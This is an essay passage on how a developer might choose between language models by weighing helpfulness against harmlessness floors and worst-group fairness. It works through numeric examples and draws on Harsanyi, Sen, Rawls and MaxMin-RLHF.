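A developer compares two models on a million requests. The first gives helpful answers 80% of the time and harmless ones 99.5% of the time, so 5,000 answers are harmful. The second gives helpful answers 78% of the time and harmless ones 99.99% of the time, so 100 are harmful.

The worst-objective target and an equally weighted average both select the first model. The worst-objective target does so because helpfulness is the lower score for both models, and the first model scores higher on it. If a dangerous answer can seriously injure someone, the developer should choose the second model, since a two-point gain in helpfulness doesn't justify 4,900 more dangerous answers. A harmlessness floor of 99.9% would give that result, and she should check it separately for every group of users.

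She can't set the floor at 100%, because only a model that never answers could guarantee it. Harsanyi makes the same point about someone who turns down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. The floor should depend on the harm and be much stricter for lethal advice than for advice that might cause a stomach ache. If neither model meets it, she should release neither.

### Groups that disagree about tone

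Suppose 80% of users like a warm tone, while the other 20% prefer a blunt one and are hard to please. A warm model gives the two groups satisfaction of 0.90 and 0.45, and a neutral model gives them 0.60 and 0.50. The neutral model is better under the worst-group target, even though it lowers the larger group's satisfaction by 0.30 and raises the smaller group's by 0.05.

Sen illustrates the same problem with people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. A rule that equalises satisfaction would give them more income. Rawls avoids this by measuring primary goods, and he holds people responsible for their tastes.

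The developer should let users choose the tone, which removes most of the conflict. If she has to set one tone for everyone, she should use the average, with a floor that rules out insults.

Some disagreements about style reflect differences in what users need. In the larger test by Chakraborty and colleagues, one pair of groups disagreed about friendliness, and another about whether a school pupil or a PhD student should be able to follow the answer. MaxMin-RLHF treats the two disagreements alike, but the case for protecting the worst-off is much stronger in the second, because a pupil who can't understand an answer gets no help from it.
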